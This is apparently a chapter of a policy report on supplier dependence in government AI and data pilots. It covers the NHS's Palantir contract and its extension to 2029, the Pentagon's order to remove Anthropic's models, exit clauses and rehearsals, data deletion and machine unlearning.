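Palantir began handling COVID data for the NHS in 2020 for £1. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British business, defended this before MPs as a way to try software before buying it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The committee's chair answered that small companies cannot afford to work for nothing. Palantir won the platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, after an open procurement in 2023 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026).

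Mosley called the technical risk of lock-in "extremely low". The platform keeps data in open formats and code in common languages such as Python, and the NHS owns both. But he accepted that a customer who left would have to replace the connections to hospitals' own systems.

Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told another group of MPs that the platform was like a bank vault with tools inside, where anyone moving to a different vault can take the contents but not the tools. He thought the organisations that had the least technology beforehand were most at risk. Greater Manchester built its own system from separate components and can replace one without replacing the others. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) also records the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt's advice to seek a warranty that the NHS's common data model contains nothing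 Palantir owns. Officials replied that the NHS owns the model and the tools.

Both accounts can be right, because a customer may own everything it needs and still take years to move it to a new platform. Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, said such transitions take one to three years. Development on the old platform would have to stop so that the new one could catch up. The original procurement alone had taken more than 15 months.

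The contract has an initial term of three years, with options to extend by two years, one year and one year (Gill, *Palantir*, 2026). To leave in March 2027, the government had to give notice by December 2026. In June, a committee of MPs recommended that the government leave and publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year (Computer Weekly, *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*). On 16 November the health minister James Frith instead announced an extension to 2029, which he called "a bridge, not the destination".

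Campaigners disagree about how much they won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) welcomed the end date of March 2029, but Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) objects that ministers could have ended the contract now. According to EuropeanPowell's *One end date is not an exit* (2026), Hegarty's organisation, Foxglove, says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends, which would have made a 2027 exit possible. The government has confirmed that the contract requires Palantir to help with migration, but its answer to parliament did not say for how long (Smyth, *NHS*, 2025).

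The new timetable leaves little time for a handover. The government plans to start buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the procurement to take 18 months. If it starts in July, it will choose a supplier around January 2029, two months before the contract ends, but if it starts in October, it will finish after the contract has ended. Unless much of the handover happens during the procurement, ministers may need one of the remaining one-year extensions.

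Ministers also decided without the independent evaluation of the platform, whose final report is due in 2029. A ministry running a pilot can avoid this by setting the dates for the contract and the evaluation at the start. The contract should end automatically unless someone signs an extension, and the evaluation should be finished early enough to leave time to move off the platform before then.

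### Why dependence weakens security

The time needed to leave a supplier belongs in the risk assessment, because a ministry that discovers its supplier is careless has to keep its records there until it can leave. Suppose an audit shows that the yearly chance of a breach is 10%, not the 2% the ministry had assumed. If the ministry can leave within a month, the chance of a breach in that time is about 0.9%. If leaving takes eighteen months, the chance is about 15%.

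Dependence also makes it harder to find out what the supplier can see or has kept. In 2026 England's National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, raised concerns about outside engineers' access to an area of the NHS platform where data is still identifiable. The published impact assessment had mentioned only NHS staff. The minister said the wording was wrong but the access had not changed, and an official said external contractors must renew their access every three months. NHS England logs the access, and a separate team within the same organisation audits it. Without a strong alternative, a customer can request an outside audit but cannot make it a condition of staying.

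A supplier may also keep knowledge that no audit finds. Shadbolt pointed out that Palantir will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and which questions they ask of their data. Martin Wrigley, an MP who spent decades building such systems, said the contract assigns this know-how to Palantir. This gives the company an advantage over rivals at the next tender, though it breaches no one's privacy.

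The service can also disappear because of a dispute unrelated to the pilot. The American defence department's break with the AI company Anthropic shows how quickly this can happen.

### The order to remove Anthropic's models

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company allowed national security work with its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused that term on 26 February.

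According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, so units could keep using the models until early September at the latest.

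Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems presented a risk the law covers. The restrictions also apply to contractors' use of the models in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). There seems to have been no ruling since.

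Whoever was right about the terms, a unit testing a system built on Claude had at most six months to replace it, half the shortest transition Thompson described for the NHS platform. A unit that had used the models only through a standard connection could switch to another company's model and test again. A unit that had fine-tuned Claude could not take the tuned model to another supplier. It would have had to fine-tune another model on its original training data, if it still had the data.

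Before the pilot, a ministry can prepare for this by comparing the supplier's terms of use with everything it might later want to do. It should also know which of its systems would stop working if another part of the government banned the supplier.

### What suppliers offer in return

Suppliers answer that the alternatives may be less safe. A health ministry with six engineers cannot monitor a platform day and night, while a large cloud company employs teams to do that and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Indonesia's immigration service was back within days of the 2024 ransomware attack because staff moved it to a commercial cloud. Few agencies could build their own software to record who has seen what and tie access to a stated purpose as well as a person's job, which Mosley told MPs Palantir's software can do.

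Public bodies also struggle to hire the people who would make them independent of suppliers. An MP on the health committee said that data engineers earned about £49,000 in the NHS and £70,000 or more in private companies. An official answered that £49,000 was the entry level and that engineers on his team earned up to £90,000. Hennessy said that the NHS had lost skilled staff to redundancy, and that failing to develop its workforce had left it too reliant on its suppliers.

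Splitting the work among several suppliers is not necessarily safer. Each one adds administrators, accounts and connections that an intruder could use, and none of them may feel responsible when something fails between two systems. For a small agency, one competent supplier with good exit arrangements is probably better than three that nobody has time to supervise. But the agency needs at least two or three of its own staff who understand the pipeline to judge whether those arrangements work.

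### Writing the exit into the contract

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 sets rules for buying AI. Contracts must bar suppliers from training their commercial or public AI on an agency's non-public data, or on the results produced from it, without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also seek terms that let them move data and models elsewhere and that require the supplier to share its staff's knowledge. The memorandum covers tenders issued since October 2025 but exempts national security systems, so agencies running pilots with classified defence records need to negotiate these terms themselves.

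The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch since September 2025. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the supplier erases it. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may not charge for switching, and until then they may charge no more than the switch costs them.

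In the home-care estimate, abolishing the fee saves £10,000 out of £3 million. The Act does not require anyone to rewrite the ministry's pipeline or retrain its staff. Its switching rules do not cover a test version that a supplier provides for a limited time for evaluation, and its ban on fees does not cover services built mainly to one customer's needs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules further for some custom-made services, so the ministry should check the text in force. Copying the Act's deadlines into the contract would make them binding even if the Act did not cover the service.

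The contract should name details that a general promise leaves out. Asked in parliament which export formats the NHS contract specifies, whether Palantir must hand over the code and what a final audit would include, the government answered only that the contract has "comprehensive audit and exit mechanisms" (Smyth) and gave a link to the text. For the home-care pilot, an exit annex could list:

- the formats of every exported table, which other software must be able to read
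- the code of the pipeline, with the versions of all packages it uses
- the weights of every model trained on the pool, with the settings and training code
- the price of help during the move, per day, fixed before the pilot starts
- the subcontractors who hold copies

Owning a tuned model is of little use to the ministry if the model cannot run without the supplier. The ministry can require developers to fine-tune only models with downloadable weights, so that it can run the result on any suitable computer. If the best available model exists only as a service, the ministry should keep the training examples and test questions in a format that is not tied to the supplier, so that it can tune a replacement.

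A ban on reusing the data is hard to check. The ministry can plant a few invented pensioners in the pool, different ones in each developer's copy. If a later product can complete an invented person's record, the ministry will know whose copy the record came from. If no product does, the data may still have been reused, since a model can learn from the records without memorising the invented ones.

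### Rehearsing the exit

Mosley told MPs that when a British government programme on cross-border trade ended, officials exported their data and code from Palantir's platform, as far as he knew without difficulty. Wrigley had heard that the company resisted the shutdown. A ministry can avoid such arguments by making the move itself once, while the supplier is still keen to please. For the home-care pilot, the rehearsal should take place before the municipalities start to use the scores:

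1. Ministry staff take the latest export and the documentation to computers that the technology firm does not control.
2. They rebuild the joined table from the original hospital and tax files.
3. They run the model on 1,000 pensioners and compare the scores with those of the live service.
4. They write down how long each step took and every question they had to ask the firm.
5. They repair what failed and try again.

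The questions from the fourth step are the most useful result because they show what only the supplier knows. The rehearsal also replaces the guess in the cost estimate with a measurement. If the measured cost of moving is £1 million, the supplier can charge at most about £333,000 a year extra over the next three years. Spending £300,000 on rehearsals and open formats to reach that point would be good value.

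The test data in the copy needs the same protection as the pool, so the second set of computers must also be a secure workspace. A cautious ministry can rehearse with synthetic records first.

### Closing the pilot

On the last day, the ministry closes the developers' accounts and stops all exports. Before deleting the data, staff have to finish any test that compares a model with its training records and copy out the code and logs they mean to keep.

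The governments also need a list of all copies of the data, which is longer than most people expect. If the firm kept seven nightly, eight weekly and eighteen monthly backups, the pool has 33 copies, plus the reduced tables in three workspaces. Parts of records also end up in temporary files, error reports and search indexes. Forty municipalities hold lists of scores, and the query service has logged what their coordinators typed in. The list should include who will delete each copy and by what date. Recording each copy as it is made is much easier than compiling the list at the end of the pilot.

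Nobody can prove that a copy does not exist, so the ministry has to collect several weaker kinds of evidence. A recipient's confirmation of deletion, such as UK Biobank asks for, is only a statement. The ministry can get better evidence from systems it controls. If it held the master key, its own security module records when staff destroyed the key, and every backup encrypted under that key becomes unreadable at once. For copies under the firm's control, the contract can require a signed certificate that names each storage system, the method, the date and the subcontractors. Ministry staff can then pick two backups from the list and ask the firm to restore them while they watch, since a successful restore would show that the firm had not deleted them.

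Deletion also makes it harder to warn people later. If pooled records turn up online a year after the pilot, EU law gives the ministry 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the ministry must also tell them without undue delay. But the leaked rows carry codes in place of names, and the ministry may have destroyed the table that matches codes to names. It could instead keep that table sealed in another office for a fixed period, such as two years, and say so in its privacy notice. A thief who took both the table and the rows could identify everybody, so the office that keeps the table should have no copy of the pool.

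Writing to 700,000 pensioners about a leak would cost about £700,000 at £1 a letter. The contract should say who pays if the supplier caused the leak. The letter should say which details leaked and what the reader can do about it. Pensioners will probably also want a telephone number.

### What happens to the models

Models retain what they learned from the pooled data after the pool is deleted, so the ministry has to decide whether to adopt each model, keep it sealed for audit or destroy it. Unused models can still leak data, so destruction should be the default for versions that were not selected, including the dozens of trial versions developers trained during the pilot.

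If the ministry had no right to use the records for training, deleting only the records lets the developer keep the benefit of that training. South Korea's justice ministry destroyed its face images, but the court case about them did not settle what should happen to the algorithms. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete both the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had built from users' photos.

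Destroying a useful model because one person asked for their data to be deleted would be excessive. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that person's influence from the trained model and keep the rest.

### Exact unlearning

The surest way to remove a person's influence from a model is to retrain it without their records. For a formula with 50 weights this takes minutes, so the home-care ministry needs no other method. Some simple models do not need retraining, because their weights can be calculated from totals. If four pensioners' incomes add up to £200,000, the average is £50,000. When the one with £80,000 withdraws, the ministry subtracts that income and divides the remaining £120,000 by three to get £40,000, exactly the average it would have had without that person. Linear regression works the same way with more totals.

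For larger models, developers can prepare for withdrawals by splitting the 700,000 pensioners at random into ten groups of 70,000, training a separate model on each, and averaging the ten predictions. If one pensioner withdraws, only one model needs retraining, which is a tenth of the work. Splitting the data reduces the work less when several people withdraw at once. Five withdrawals would affect about four of the ten models on average (10 × (1 − 0.9⁵)), and fifty would affect practically all of them.

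Each of the ten models also learns from less data. If 200 people in the pool have a rare illness, each model is trained on records from about 20 of them, so predictions for such patients get worse. The method works only if developers choose it before training.

### Approximate unlearning

Retraining a large language model for every request costs too much, so developers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights. A common method runs training backwards for the records to remove, changing the weights so that the model's error on them grows, while ordinary training on other records limits the damage. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the person. A formal version resembles the definition of differential privacy. If *M* is the training procedure, *D* the data, *x* the person's records and *U* the unlearning procedure, then for every set *S* of possible models:

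P[*U*(*M*(*D*), *x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Unlearning is exact when ε and δ are both zero. Researchers can prove such a limit for simple models, but developers of large neural networks mostly rely on tests.

Those tests are hard to get right, as the case of the 97-year-old man with the rare blood disease shows. Models trained without his row gave him a 15% chance of home care, so the model should give about 15% after successful unlearning. If it gives 70%, much of his influence remains. If it gives 1%, the method has overshot, and someone who notices that the model is strangely wrong about him can guess that he asked for deletion.

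The ministry needs models trained without his row to know that 15% is the target, but approximate unlearning was meant to avoid training such models. If it kept the 64 reference models from the release test, about 32 of them were trained without his row and can serve for comparison. It has to delete the rest, because they were trained with his row. Keeping reference models is also a risk because they are trained on personal data.

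Passing one such comparison shows only that the model answers this question as it should. Rephrasing the question, or training the model further on similar records, may bring his details back, because an approximate method can suppress an answer without removing what produced it. Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning can also weaken the protection of people whose data remained, so the ministry would have to repeat the release test for everyone.

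Inspecting a model's weights also does not establish whether a supplier has unlearned a person's data, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data give different weights. A supplier's assurance that it has done so is therefore nearly impossible to check from outside. The ministry can instead check the retraining process. If staff remove the person's row from the training table themselves and record the table's fingerprint, and the developer then retrains on that table inside the ministry's workspace, the logs are good evidence that the new model was not trained on that row.

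None of this affects model weights that recipients already hold. A ministry that expects people to withdraw, as it should if the pilot relies on their consent, therefore has a strong reason to offer the model only as a query service.
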